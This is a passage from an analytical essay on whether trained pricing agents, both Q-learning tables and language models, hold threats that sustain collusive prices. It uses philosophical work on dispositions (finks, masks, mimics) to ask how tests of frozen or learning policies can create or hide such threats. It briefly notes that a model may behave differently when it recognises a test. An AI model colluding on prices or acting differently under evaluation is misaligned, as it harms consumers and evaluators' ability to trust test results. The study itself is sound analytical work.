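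A price cut can be unprofitable even if the partner would not punish it. The agents trained against copies of themselves charged 1.50, just above the Nash price, and a 10 per cent cut loses money even if nobody responds. An observer who checked only whether the cut was profitable would mistake that loss for evidence of a threat. The agents in the last row of the table are a similar case, because they also settled at about the Nash price.

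To rule out an effect of the different starting prices, Tran and Yu held both firms at a price of 2 for eight periods and then cut one firm's price. The agents trained against the cheater still matched the cut in full. Those rewarded only for current profit lowered their price by 0.11 for each unit of the cut, less than the baseline of 0.37, and the agents trained against the copying rival or their own copies did not lower theirs at all. So when all started from the same price, only the agents trained against the cheater with credit for later profits would have punished a cut.

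In seven of the nine runs against the cheater, the copies kept a high price and punished a 10 per cent cut by matching it in full. The cut lost money in four of those runs, two of them narrowly, and was profitable in the other three. In the remaining two runs, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below, so they had no high price to enforce. With only nine runs, Tran and Yu's 95 per cent interval for the share of runs in which punishment makes the cut unprofitable is wide, from 14 to 79 per cent.

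The same full match can lead to different results depending on what the firms do next. At a price of 2, each firm earns 0.333. A firm that cuts to 1.80 earns 0.421 for one period. If the rival then copies the cut while the deviator copies the rival's earlier price, the deviator is back at 2 against a rival at 1.80 and earns 0.237. They swap prices again in the next period, and so on. The deviator's gains of 0.088 alternate with losses of 0.097, and with a discount factor of 0.95, each loss is worth 0.092 in the period of the gain before it. If this continued forever, the deviator would lose 0.18 of a period's Nash profit overall. Over nine periods, though, it has five gains and four losses, and comes out ahead by 0.20 of a period's Nash profit.

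After Tran and Yu held both firms at 2, the agents from the first run alternated in this way, and the cut was profitable over nine periods. In ordinary play, the lower price tended to persist, and the same cut lost money. The policy would punish the cut in both situations, but whether the punishment makes it unprofitable depends on the preceding history and on how many periods the observer counts.

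### Being able to punish and being disposed to

A policy may be able to punish without being disposed to. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose a conditional analysis of ability, on which, roughly, a model is able to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They put "tried" in scare quotes because they don't assume that such models are agents. The analysis of a threat also concerns what the model would do, but if its partner deviated rather than if it tried to punish.

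One way to get a language model to try punishing a price cut is to tell it to. Tran and Yu instructed Qwen3-8B, a larger relative of the model they trained, to charge the monopoly price and to answer any cut with one period at the Nash price. It lowered its price by 1.72 for each unit of a forced cut, which made the cut unprofitable. Under an ordinary prompt, which described the market and asked for profit, the same model lowered its price by only 0.09 per unit, less than ordinary competition would produce, and the cut was profitable. Qwen3-8B was therefore able to punish a cut but was not disposed to do so under the ordinary prompt.

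The two claims call for different tests. Harding and Sharadin distinguish competence from performance, noting that a model with the same capability may fail at a task under one prompt and succeed under another. They therefore treat the prompt as a background condition rather than part of the model. A tester can reasonably try several prompts before concluding that a model lacks an ability, but a test for a threat has to keep the conditions under which the agent actually cooperates. If a different prompt makes the agent retaliate, that is evidence of what the model can do, but the agent's partner faces a threat only if the agent is running under that prompt.

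Harding and Sharadin also require reliability. They imagine a model that draws every word at random. It has some chance of producing any answer, but they regard almost every claim about its abilities as false. Similarly, one price cut after one deviation is weak evidence of a threat if the agent draws its prices at random. Repeated paired tests are much better evidence. In the first run against the cheater, Tran and Yu's agents matched the forced cuts with almost no variation.

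The distinction applies less to a Q-learning table, because nobody can instruct it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishing rules by hand, one that forgives and one that doesn't, and both fitted into a table of the size their agents used. This doesn't show that a trained table with different entries can follow such a rule, because its entries would have to change.

In the trading market, Tran and Yu told pairs of models that they had agreed to order 0.35 times the asset's value, and that they must order the full value if the other trader had recently exceeded the agreed amount by more than 0.2. The response here is the change in a trader's order per unit of the asset's value, and the baseline is zero. The response to a forced deviation was 0.34 for Qwen3-8B and 0.58 for GPT-5.4-nano, an OpenAI model, but the deviation clearly lost money only against GPT-5.4-nano. In 140 tests of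 language models without such an instruction, 2 showed a response significantly above zero, and chance alone would produce about three.

In another version, Qwen3-8B traders had the same agreement but could see only the total of all orders, which includes random orders from uninformed traders. They were told to punish whenever the total rose above a threshold. Random orders often pushed it over the threshold, and together the two traders ordered 0.97 times the value instead of the agreed 0.70. When a trader really did deviate, the response was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero, and the deviation was profitable. These traders were disposed to punish a high total, and a partner's deviation raised the total too little to make much difference.

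## When a test creates, destroys or hides the disposition it looks for

When an experimenter forces one agent to cut its price to see how the other responds, the cut also reduces the other agent's profit. If that agent is still learning, it adjusts to the loss, possibly before it sets its next price. The price that the experimenter records may then come from a policy that did not exist when the test began. Other software may also change the price the policy chose before it reaches the market.

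Philosophers first described such interference using examples of wires, glasses and styrofoam dishes. Schlosser writes in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that most philosophers now reject the simple conditional analysis because of these cases. Each case has a close counterpart in a trained agent.

### Finks

In 1994, C. B. Martin described a device called an electro-fink. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. The electro-fink is attached to a dead wire and makes it live whenever a conductor touches it. The wire would therefore conduct if a conductor touched it, but it is dead until then. On its reverse cycle, the device is attached to a live wire and makes it dead on contact, so the wire would not conduct if a conductor touched it, even though it is live until then.

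Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, describes a sorcerer who has taken a liking to a fragile glass. If anyone strikes the glass, the sorcerer will instantly cast a spell that makes it unbreakable, so it would not break. Until then he does nothing to it. Lewis concludes that the glass is still fragile, because it is identical to the others from its production line, which are certainly fragile. His argument assumes that things with the same internal make-up, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions, which some philosophers deny. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if, like this glass's fragility, it would vanish as soon as someone put it to the test.

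For a counterpart in the pricing game, suppose two firms both charge 1.78. One firm's policy is a neural network, whose weights are the numbers that training adjusts. With its present weights, the network would charge 1.54 if the rival cut its price to 1.61. But the firm has left learning switched on. When the rival makes that cut, the firm's profit for the period falls from 0.323 to 0.230, and an update to the weights follows. A network's outputs all depend on shared weights, so an update prompted by one situation can change what the network does in another. Suppose this update happens to make the network charge 1.78 after a cut instead of 1.54. The firm then doesn't respond to the rival's cut, although its policy had a punishing response until the cut arrived.

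The learning algorithm corresponds to the sorcerer here. If the policy is the rule that training has fixed so far, the algorithm that revises it is separate from the policy. A copy of the network with learning switched off is then like an unprotected glass from the same production line.

Learning can also create a punishing response. Take a Q-learning agent in the prisoner's dilemma that observes only its partner's last move and cooperates whatever that move was. After a defection, its estimate is 20.2 for cooperating and 20.0 for defecting. The discount factor is 0.95 and the learning rate 0.15. If the partner keeps defecting, each further round of cooperation earns the agent 0, and the higher estimate falls:

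0.85 × 20.2 + 0.15 × (0 + 0.95 × 20.2) = 20.05.

Another such round lowers the estimate for cooperating to 19.90. Defecting now has the higher estimate, so the agent switches to it, and earning 1 a round keeps that estimate at 20. A partner that kept defecting would therefore face retaliation from its fourth defection onwards, although the original table contained no retaliation. The repeated defections create the disposition being tested for, as the electro-fink does on its ordinary cycle. A test that forced only one defection would miss this even with learning on, because the agent would cooperate in the next round and find its partner cooperating again.

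### Whether a fink has time to act

Some defenders of the simple analysis doubt that finks can work. If the disposition lasts for a moment after the stimulus arrives, the object should respond. If the disposition vanishes at the same instant, the example requires a kind of causation that we never see.

Lewis replies that many responses take time. If the response in question is a current that lasts long enough to electrocute someone, the electro-fink on its reverse cycle can be an ordinary circuit breaker, which cuts off the current after it starts to flow. The disposition to electrocute is then finkish, although the disposition to start conducting is not.

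The same division appears in a Q-learning table. After a price cut, the agent updates only the entry for the price it charged in the situation where the cut took place. Its next price comes from a different entry, so learning cannot erase the start of the punishment, though it can shorten the rest.

Suppose both firms respond to a cut by charging roughly the Nash price. When both have just done so, the agent values charging the low price again at 6.00 and charging a higher price at 5.98. A frozen agent would keep the low price for as long as its rival did. A learning agent earns about 0.22 in each such period, which lowers its estimate for the low price to 5.988 and then to 5.976, so it raises its price after three low periods in all. A disposition to hold the low price for ten periods would be finkish in this agent, because learning during the price war would remove it. The shorter price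 war still makes the cut to 1.61 unprofitable, because the deviator gains 0.032 from the cut and loses about 0.1 in each low period. With a network, there is no guarantee that the price war will last long enough, because one update can change any of the network's outputs.

A disposition can also disappear before the stimulus arrives. *How to Speak of the Colors* (Johnston, 1992) describes an imaginary shy chameleon that is green in the dark but senses when someone is about to look at it and turns red. Rhodopsin, the light-sensitive chemical in the rods of the eye, is a similar real case. It is crimson in near darkness, but good light bleaches it yellow and then transparent. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

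### Masks and mimics

A mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks its manifestation. Johnston's example is a fragile glass cup with packing inside. A cup breaks in three stages: a few bonds give way, the cup deforms, and then many bonds give way at once. The packing prevents the deformation, so the cup would survive a blow, but it is still fragile because the packing has not changed the glass. Alexander Bird calls such interference an antidote. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird 2004) illustrates it with a drug that leaves a poison unchanged but changes the body so that the poison does no harm.

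For a pricing agent, the packing could be a filter that replaces any price below 1.75 with the last price the firm charged. The filter has no effect while both firms charge 1.78. If the rival cuts its price to 1.61, the network's weights are unchanged and it still outputs 1.54, as it did without the filter, but the filter sends 1.78 to the market.

Turyn (2021), in *On dispositional masks*, counts anything that makes the manifestation less likely or weaker as a mask, so a mask need not block the response completely. A filter that let the price fall to 1.70 but no further would be one. The firm would visibly respond to the cut, but the deviator could still earn 0.321 against a rival charging 1.70, almost as much as before its cut.

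Mimics produce the response without the disposition. Lewis describes a Hater of Styrofoam, who tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears the sound of it being struck. With the Hater nearby, the dish would end up broken if struck, but it seems wrong to call it fragile. Suppose a firm's pricing network charges 1.78 whatever its rival does. When the rival cuts its price, the firm's sales fall and set off an alert, and a manager overrides the network and charges 1.54. The network's steady price helps cause the alert, just as the dish's structure helps cause the sound, but the network is not disposed to punish anyone.

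Tran and Yu's comparison of two copies of a market, only one of which has a deviation, would rule out a coincidence such as a sale that the firm had already scheduled. But the manager lowers the price only in the copy with the deviation, so a researcher using the comparison would attribute a full punishment to the network. The researcher could also mistake a general tendency of play to return to one set of prices for punishment.

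Lewis thinks the Hater shows only that we use "fragile" for things that break by a certain direct process, and that it tells us nothing about dispositions in general. We call HIV lethal, for example, even though it kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences against other infections. A threat that belongs to a policy is more like fragility, since the punishing price has to come from the policy. The deviating firm may not care where the price comes from, since it loses the same amount either way.

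### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis's repair starts from the causal basis of a disposition, the property that would join with the stimulus to cause the response. In a fragile glass this might be a certain molecular structure. The sorcerer would prevent the break by removing that structure, so the analysis asks what would happen if the glass kept it. Slightly simplified in wording, it runs:

A thing is disposed at time *t* to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it has at *t* some intrinsic property *B* that meets this condition. For some later time *t*′, if the stimulus occurred at *t* and the thing kept *B* until *t*′, the stimulus and the thing's having *B* would together cause the response, with no other intrinsic property of the thing needed to complete the cause.

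Each condition in Lewis's version affects which things count as having the disposition. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. The thing has to have *B* already, which rules out the dead wire. It has to keep *B* long enough for the response to occur, which lets in the sorcerer's glass. *B* also has to cause the response; otherwise the glass's colour would qualify as *B* whenever the glass broke.

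The last condition excludes things that have only part of the basis for a disposition. Suppose a network already registers a rival's price cut in its internal calculations, but nothing connects this to its own price until the network learns to respond by being exploited. Registering the cut would then be one cause of the eventual punishment but not a complete cause within the network, so the network does not yet have the disposition.

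Freezing a policy applies this analysis in an experiment. The weights, or the entries of a table, are the obvious candidate for *B*, and freezing keeps them unchanged until the policy has responded. The test therefore shows how the policy would respond with its existing weights, even if the deviation would change those weights in ordinary use.

A test should not freeze everything inside the agent. A glass cannot break if its whole internal character stays the same, because it could not bend, vibrate or crack. This defeats a shorter analysis that Lewis considers, on which a glass is fragile if it would break when struck while its whole internal character stayed the same. Similarly, an agent's record of recent prices has to change for the agent to register the price cut. A good frozen test therefore fixes the weights and lets the observations change.

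### Four versions of one test

There are four possible tests involving the network that would lose its punishing response and the filter that blocks prices below 1.75. Both firms start at 1.78, and an experimenter forces the rival down to 1.61 for one period. The table shows the firm's price in the next period and the rival's gain or loss from the cut, assuming that both firms then return to 1.78.

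| | Learning off | Learning on |
|---|---|---|
| **No filter** | Network outputs 1.54; firm charges 1.54; rival loses at least 0.035 | Network outputs 1.78; firm charges 1.78; rival gains 0.032 |
| **Filter** | Network outputs 1.54; firm charges 1.78; rival gains 0.032 | Network outputs 1.78; firm charges 1.78; rival gains 0.032 |

When learning and the filter are both off, the policy punishes the price cut. When only learning is on, the disposition is finkish, because the policy had it when the cut arrived but lost it before the next period. When only the filter is on, the disposition is masked, because the network still outputs the low price but the filter keeps it from reaching the market. When both are on, learning has already removed the low price from the network's output, so the filter has nothing to block.

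An observer who saw only market prices could not distinguish three of these cells from tests of a network that always charges 1.78. The observer could identify the masked case by looking at the network's output. They would also need a copy of the weights from before the update to identify the finkish case.

When applied to the firm's market price, the simple analysis finds a threat only in the top left cell. Lewis's analysis also finds one in the top right cell, because the network starts with the same weights in both. The two analyses therefore differ on whether to switch learning off for the test, and no experiment can settle this. A frozen test assumes that the weights stay as they are, whereas a learning test assumes only the rival's price cut and lets its consequences follow.

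Even when the frozen and learning tests agree, they may not reveal the same disposition. Lewis describes a glass whose fragility has one causal basis. If struck, the glass would lose that basis and immediately gain another. It is fragile and would break, but the break would not manifest the fragility it had beforehand. A network's disposition could change basis in the same way. Suppose the network now copies its rival's last price, and the update after a cut replaces the copying with a rule of charging 1.61 after any loss of sales. A cut to 1.61 would bring the same response with learning on or off. Only the original policy would also follow a price rise, so agreement on one cut is no evidence that the two policies agree elsewhere.

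### Why masks survive the reform

Lewis's analysis handles finks, which work by removing the causal basis, because it supposes that the basis stays. But a mask leaves the basis intact, as when the packed cup keeps its molecular structure and still doesn't break. Freezing the weights likewise leaves the filter in place, and the firm still charges 1.78 in the bottom left cell of the table. Bird says more generally that a response requires both the causal basis and suitable surroundings, and that a fink removes the basis while an antidote disturbs the surroundings.

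Lewis suggests describing the stimulus more carefully. A poison is disposed to kill someone who swallows it without its antidote, and the network is disposed to punish a price cut when no filter intervenes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is hard to reconcile with Lewis's argument about the sorcerer, in which the protected glass counted as fragile because an identical, unprotected glass was fragile. By the same reasoning, the packed cup should be disposed to break when someone strikes it, and the description of the stimulus need not mention packing.

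Schlosser tries to extend the reform instead. He argues that we ordinarily assume a stimulus affects the response only by working together with the causal basis, so we can ask what the thing would do if that assumption held. This covers a filter that switches on because the rival has cut its price, since the cut then also affects the firm's price through the filter.

Another solution keeps the simple analysis and redescribes the examples. In 2006 Choi defended the simple analysis by arguing that Lewis already deals with the Hater and the antidote by choosing the stimulus and response carefully. If that is allowed, the same method deals with finks, and the reform is unnecessary. The packed cup is not disposed to break when someone strikes it, but it is disposed to break when someone strikes it without the packing, and each statement agrees with its own simple conditional. Similarly, the network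 would be disposed to punish a cut when learning and the filter are both off, but not in the conditions under which it runs.

Lars Gundersen also defends the simple analysis, but he appeals to the meaning of "would". On his account, "the glass would break if someone struck it" requires only that striking the glass leads to breaking in standard or sufficiently similar circumstances, so an unusual case in which the glass survives does not make the sentence false.

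Cheng replies in *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* that neither defence gives us a usable test. Choi needs a complete list of the factors that could interfere, and it is hard to write one without saying, in effect, that a thing is fragile if it would break unless something stopped its fragility from showing. Gundersen does not say which circumstances are standard. The first problem is milder for trained agents than for glasses, because an engineer with access to the whole system can list the update rule, the price filter and the manager's override without using the word "threat". The second is harder, because a firm might treat learning as the standard condition while an auditor might prefer to freeze the policy.

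Bird has a further objection to building the absence of every antidote into the stimulus. Dimercaprol is an antidote to arsenic but not to snake venom. If poisons are disposed to kill only in the absence of any antidote to any poison, then that disposition cannot explain the death of someone who takes dimercaprol and is then bitten by a cobra. The same problem arises for threats, because agents can punish in different ways. Some might lower prices and others might flood the market with stock. A price filter masks only the first method, so a definition that required the absence of every mask could not explain a punishment by flooding in a market with a price filter. It is better for the definition to list only the interference relevant to the policy under test.

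### An agent that cancels its own retaliation

The sorcerer, the packing and the manager are all separate from the thing they interfere with, but interference could also come from within an agent.

Suppose a language-model agent with frozen weights writes itself a note before setting each price. With a blank note, it would answer a price cut to 1.61 by charging 1.54. But whenever its sales fall, it writes that the fall was probably due to chance and that it should keep its price. With this note in its prompt, it charges 1.78. The agent's own note prevents it from retaliating every time, without any learning algorithm or filter.

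Bird discusses an irascible man who controls his temper. If the man takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid, he loses the basis of his irascibility, so his irascibility is finkish. If he bites his tongue, he stays irascible but does not show it. The note is more like biting his tongue, because it does not change the weights.

Whether the agent holds a threat at all is disputed. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that a thing with an internal fink or mask lacks the disposition. For example, someone who produces no lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, is still lactose intolerant when they add lactase to a milky drink. If their own body produced the enzyme, they would lack the intolerance, rather than have it along with a built-in antidote.

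They also show that whether a thing has a disposition depends on where we draw its boundary. A pile of uranium above a certain mass is disposed to melt down. A fail-safe mechanism drops boron rods into the pile when radiation rises, which stops the reaction. The uranium alone keeps its disposition throughout. The uranium with its raised rods has the disposition finkishly, because the mechanism would remove it by dropping the rods. The uranium, rods and mechanism together are not disposed to melt down at all. By the same reasoning, the language model's weights are disposed to produce a punishing price, but the agent that includes the notes is not.

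In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield explains the verdict by saying that when we ascribe a disposition to a thing, we have its whole internal state in mind. A glass enchanted in advance to turn rubbery by itself when struck is oddly robust rather than fragile. Every exact duplicate of that glass is enchanted too, whereas the sorcerer's glass has an unprotected duplicate that is clearly fragile.

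Lewis would give a different answer, because he allows that one thing may have two opposite dispositions at once, each with its own basis, provided that one of them is finkish. The philosopher Randolph Clarke also accepts internal finks, and describes a strong man who loses his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. Choi objects that if internal interference never removed a disposition, we would have to say, wrongly, that aluminium is disposed to rust. Aluminium has the kind of structure that makes metals rust, but it quickly forms a protective oxide layer.

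Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, proposes a way to separate plausible cases of opposed dispositions from absurd ones. The same thing cannot have two opposed dispositions if both concern the same circumstances and both almost always produce their response. It can have both if they concern different circumstances, or if each requires only a weaker tendency to produce its response. Someone can be disposed to score in a football game and also to drop the ball, because even good players do not score every time they try.

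This helps with agents that draw their words at random. If the cancelling note appeared after 70 per cent of price cuts and the agent punished the other 30 per cent, we could reasonably say it had a weak disposition to punish and a stronger one to let cuts pass. If the note appears after every cut, as in the original example, there is little reason to say the agent as a whole holds a threat. An experimenter could reveal the punishing price only by deleting the note, which would amount to testing a different agent.

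The same reasoning affects the choice between testing an agent with frozen weights and testing it while it learns. If the learning algorithm counts as part of the agent, forgetting triggered by a deviation is an internal fink. On Handfield and Bird's view, the agent then never held the threat it appears to hold when its weights are frozen.

### A real threat that gives no reason to cooperate

Lewis's analysis describes a policy as it is before anyone disturbs it. In Lewis's sense, a live wire attached to a circuit breaker is a real hazard, even though it won't electrocute anyone who touches it. But a partner considering a price cut needs to know what would happen afterwards. A one-period cut against the finkish network gains 0.032, so a rival with full knowledge of the network's weights and learning algorithm would have good reason to make it.

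The opposite case is equally awkward for him. On his analysis, the Q-learning agent that has not yet learned to retaliate holds no threat. But a partner would still do better to cooperate with it, because permanent defection would earn the partner 5 in each of the first three rounds and 1 in every round after that, a discounted total of 31.4, while cooperation would earn it 60.

An experimenter who wants to know whether a deviation would be unprofitable should test the agent with the same learning, filters and notes that its partner would face. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested frozen policies, so their results apply directly only to a partner facing a frozen policy. If the agent updates its network between the partner's price cut and its own next price, the same initial weights could pass the frozen test and still let the partner undercut profitably.

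## The mechanistic view: a threat needs an internal basis of the right kind

A pricing program might restart whenever its market data look unusual, charge a low default price for five periods, and then return to its usual high price. If a rival undercut it, the program would restart, and the rival would lose more from the low prices than it gained from the cut. The program would therefore punish price cuts enough to make them unprofitable, but it would respond to a lost data connection in the same way.

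On the mechanistic view, this program holds no threat. A policy holds a threat only if it detects that the partner has left the cooperative path and punishes because of it. Detecting a departure requires an internal state specific to departures, but the program's "unusual data" state also occurs in many other situations.

This requirement excludes accidents, such as a hostile table entry set by a coin toss. It also explains why the result of one test can help predict others. If a policy lowers its price whenever its partner's price differs from the settled price, its response to one cut is good evidence of how it will respond to the next, whereas a response that came from a single entry that happened to be low is evidence about that entry only.

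Lewis's analysis requires only an internal property that would cause the response, and the restarting program has one. The obvious objection to requiring more is that a rival would be as unwise to undercut the restarting program as to undercut grim.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso applied a demanding standard of this kind to Q-learning agents. Following the economists James Friedman and Dilip Abreu, they count a rule as a punishment scheme only if it prescribes a course of play and responds to deviations in a way that makes them unprofitable. Nearly all of their 1,024 pairs of agents lower their price after a forced cut, but they ran five audits on the pairs' frozen tables and concluded that none found a punishment mechanism.

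### Price rises bring price wars too

The first audit raised one agent's price to the monopoly price for one period instead of cutting it. A firm that raises its price alone loses customers to its rival, so the rival has nothing to deter. Yet the rival lowered its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, from about 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then returned to their settled levels, as they do after a cut. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) had already found that price rises lead to price wars, and that some agents settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and penalise departures from them.

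These results rule out a policy that responds only to being undercut, but not one that responds to any departure from the settled path, as textbook trigger strategies often do. The pricing version of grim, for example, would respond to a price rise by setting the competitive price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept this, and Epivent and Lambin describe the behaviour as "admissible in equilibrium".

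The responses are also too regular to be accidents. The price 1.78 is the tenth of the 15 available, so an entry filled in at random would be lower 60 per cent of the time. The trained agents went lower after 99 per cent of cuts and 94 per cent of rises. Ordinary competition does not explain the response to a rise, because a firm maximising its current profit against a rival at the monopoly price would charge about 1.66. Copying does not explain it either, because a policy that copied its rival's last price would have raised its own.

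Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, proposes that such responses come from errors made early in training rather than from enforcement. Each agent estimates the value of each price while its rival is also experimenting, and the resulting errors can persist long after the experiments stop. Lambin argues that this process produces both the high prices and the apparent punishments, without either causing the other. He supports this by reporting that agents with no memory, which cannot punish, also reach prices above the Nash level.

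If Lambin is right, the low off-path prices are leftovers from early training. But someone writing out a grim rule would produce the same table, with a high price in its settled state and low prices everywhere else. If a threat is a disposition of the finished policy, it doesn't matter how the table came about, just as a glass can be fragile whether or not its maker meant it to be.

### Undercutting an opponent that punishes

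For the second audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each of the 2,048 agents with a scripted grim opponent for 50 periods. They started play at the cooperative price because, from a random start, grim would usually treat the first price as a defection and never cooperate. Within four periods, 1,577 agents (77 per cent) had undercut grim and set off its permanent punishment, and they never cooperated again. Against nine scripted opponents, the agents' average price index was 0.155, ranging only from 0.12 against a rival that always charged the Nash price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price.

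Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent. They reason that an agent with a retaliation rule should play differently against an opponent that punishes. But retaliation is a response to a partner's deviation, and this test shows how the agent plays when its partner has not deviated. A grim-trigger opponent charges the cooperative price until the agent undercuts it, so before then no frozen policy could treat it differently from a rival that always charges that price.

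The starting price may also account for some of the undercutting. The pairs had settled on different prices, and many on cycles, so a common starting price must have been off-path for many of them. The first audit shows that these agents usually respond to an off-path state by lowering their price, which would count as a defection under Grim.

The audit does show that most of the agents are not deterred by grim, but not whether they would deter another agent. Tran and Yu's agents trained against the copying rival are the reverse case, since they had learned not to undercut a rival that would respond, but would not respond to being undercut themselves.

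### Reaction functions and best responses

In the third audit, they examined each agent's reaction function, which gives the agent's next price for each possible last price of its rival, assuming that its own last price was the settled one. They compared this with the price that would earn the most in a single period, which rises steadily with the rival's price. They measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. Across 2,048 agents, the correlation averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. They conclude that the off-path policy has no best-response structure that could support a threat.

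This test draws on the idea of a credible threat. People may not carry out a punishment that would leave them worse off, so game theorists ask whether punishing would be in the punisher's interest when the time comes. A frozen policy will do whatever its table specifies, even without such an incentive.

The correlation with the best-response curve is also a poor sign of punishment. A grim-style rule charges 1.78 if both firms charged it in the previous period and the Nash price otherwise. Its reaction function is flat except for one high value at the tenth price, so its correlation is only 0.12. A more forgiving rule, which charges the Nash price after any rival price below 1.78 and 1.78 otherwise, has a correlation of 0.85. Copying the rival's last price gives a correlation of 1. All three rules punish a price cut, but the grim-style rule, which is the strictest, has a lower correlation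 than the average trained agent.

The wide range of correlations suggests that training did not give the agents a common rule for responding to a rival's price, even though nearly all of them lower their own prices after the standard cut.

### When every road leads back

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso consider the fourth audit pivotal. When two frozen policies play each other, the last two prices determine the next two. There are only 225 possible pairs of prices, so play must eventually return to a pair it has already visited, and from then on it repeats. The price or cycle it repeats is an attractor, and the starting points that lead there are its basin.

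They traced play from all 225 states in every pair. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every state led to the same attractor. After a forced deviation, play returned exactly to its earlier prices in 5,079 of 5,120 trials, or 99.2 per cent. To see how much of this comes from training, they ran the same test on pairs of tables filled with random values:

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
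| Average share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Exact return after a deviation | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average steps to return | 5.14 | 14.08 |

These figures undermine one part of the usual evidence for punishment, the recovery of prices after a cut. Researchers had read the initial fall in prices as punishment and the recovery as forgiveness. But if play ends up at the same prices from any starting point, its recovery after a cut is not evidence of a response to cuts in particular, and even random tables usually recover.

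The fall in prices is another matter. In the prisoner's dilemma, the number of attractors says nothing about whether a policy punishes:

| Policy paired with its own copy | Attractors | After one forced defection | Punishes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | Cooperation resumes at once | No |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | The players take turns defecting | Yes |
| Grim | 2 | Both defect for ever | Yes |
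| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | Both defect once, then cooperate | Yes |

Two win-stay, lose-shift players return to cooperation from every state, as do two players that always cooperate. But after one player defects, the win-stay, lose-shift pair spends a round in mutual defection before it returns. If the payoffs are 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and the discount factor is 0.95, a player that defects once and then follows its policy again earns 4 + 0.95 = 4.95 over the two rounds, against 3 + 2.85 = 5.85 for cooperating. Defecting leaves the player 0.90 worse off, even though mutual cooperation is the pair's only attractor.

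Lopes de Moraes and De Losso write that, with a single attractor, play after a defection and play after a price rise "cannot differ". This is true of where play ends, but the routes there can differ, and so can the losses along them. Any punishment happens along the route. In their own pairs, the deviator lost an average of 0.208 on the way back from a price cut, and it would have lost nothing if the pair had gone straight back.

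### Rules written by hand

The fifth audit tests whether a table of this size is too small to hold a punishing rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote their two punishing rules by hand. The forgiving rule charges the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold. The grim rule does the same, but also stays at the Nash price whenever its own last price was the Nash price, so a policy with only one period of memory can punish forever. Against a rival that undercut for five periods and then stopped, the forgiving rule punished for exactly five periods and the grim rule never stopped punishing.

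This shows that the table could hold a punishing rule. It is not evidence that the trained agents lack one, because the other four audits have shown something weaker than that. The hand-written tables have clean bands of high and low prices, while the trained tables look like random speckle. However, play after a single price cut passes through only about five of the 225 states before it returns, and a speckled table and a banded one could agree on all of those.

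The hand-written rules also raise a problem for the mechanistic view. Neither rule has a separate part that detects departures. Each is a list of entries, like the trained tables, and counts as enforcing a path only because its entries form a suitable pattern. Every entry specifies what the policy would do in some situation, so requiring a lookup table to have an internal basis just means requiring more counterfactuals of the right sort to be true of it. The mechanistic view adds a further requirement only when a policy has internal processing between observation and action.

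### Whether copying counts

Tran and Yu use a more permissive standard. They count a response as enforcement if it goes beyond ordinary competition and makes the deviation unprofitable, "whatever rule produces it". By this standard, even agents that have only learned to copy their rival's last price can enforce a high price.

A copying rule doesn't enforce a path in the auditors' sense because it doesn't prescribe one, so two copying agents have no price to return to. In the first run against the cheater, 77 per cent of a 10 per cent price cut was still present in the rival's price eight periods later. Copying agents also follow price rises. The Q-learning pairs, by contrast, reliably return to their old prices, but they respond to cuts and rises alike.

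In further experiments, Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34" to the prompt, a price low enough to count as a price war against the cheater. Most of the trained policies opened at that price without any provocation, and twelve of the nineteen tested kept to it instead of the price they had learned. At least part of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from a general tendency to repeat numbers in the prompt. That tendency can't fully explain it, because agents trained from the same model against the copying rival saw the same kind of price history and ignored a price cut.

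They also trained four agents after replacing one in ten of the agents' responses to cheating with a price war. All four learned to start price wars against the cheater. But when each agent was paired with its own copy, three of the four pairs started price wars only in situations like those where the replacements had occurred, such as just after a rival undercut the monopoly price, or early in a session, which an agent can recognise because its prompt numbers the periods. At the price where the copies had settled, these pairs responded to a cut only by matching it once, and the cut was profitable. In these three policies, whatever triggers a price war is narrower than a departure from the settled path.

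Copying may still count as a threat, since philosophers generally accept that one disposition can have many causal bases. Glass, ice and dry pasta are all fragile, for different reasons. If threats are like this, a comparison with the settled price and a habit of copying could both underlie the same readiness to punish. But some disposition words apply only when a certain kind of process produces the response, as "fragile" does in Lewis's treatment of the styrofoam dish. The auditors could similarly reserve "punishment scheme" for responses with the right kind of cause.

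So the dispute is partly about the word "threat", and the better standard depends on what someone needs to know. The basis makes no difference to a firm deciding whether to undercut a particular frozen agent in particular conditions, but it matters a great deal to anyone predicting what the agent will do after its prompt changes. It seems best to count copying as a threat wherever it would punish, and to treat evidence about its basis as evidence about the range of conditions in which the threat holds.

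### Looking inside a neural network

A neural network turns its input into an output through layers of activations, which are numbers it computes anew for each input. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given time, which a network would encode in its activations, from dispositional attitudes, which are usually inactive and which it would encode in its weights. An unused threat would be dispositional. Someone who looks only at the activations during cooperative play may therefore find no trace of it, and needs to present the network with a deviation or work from the weights.

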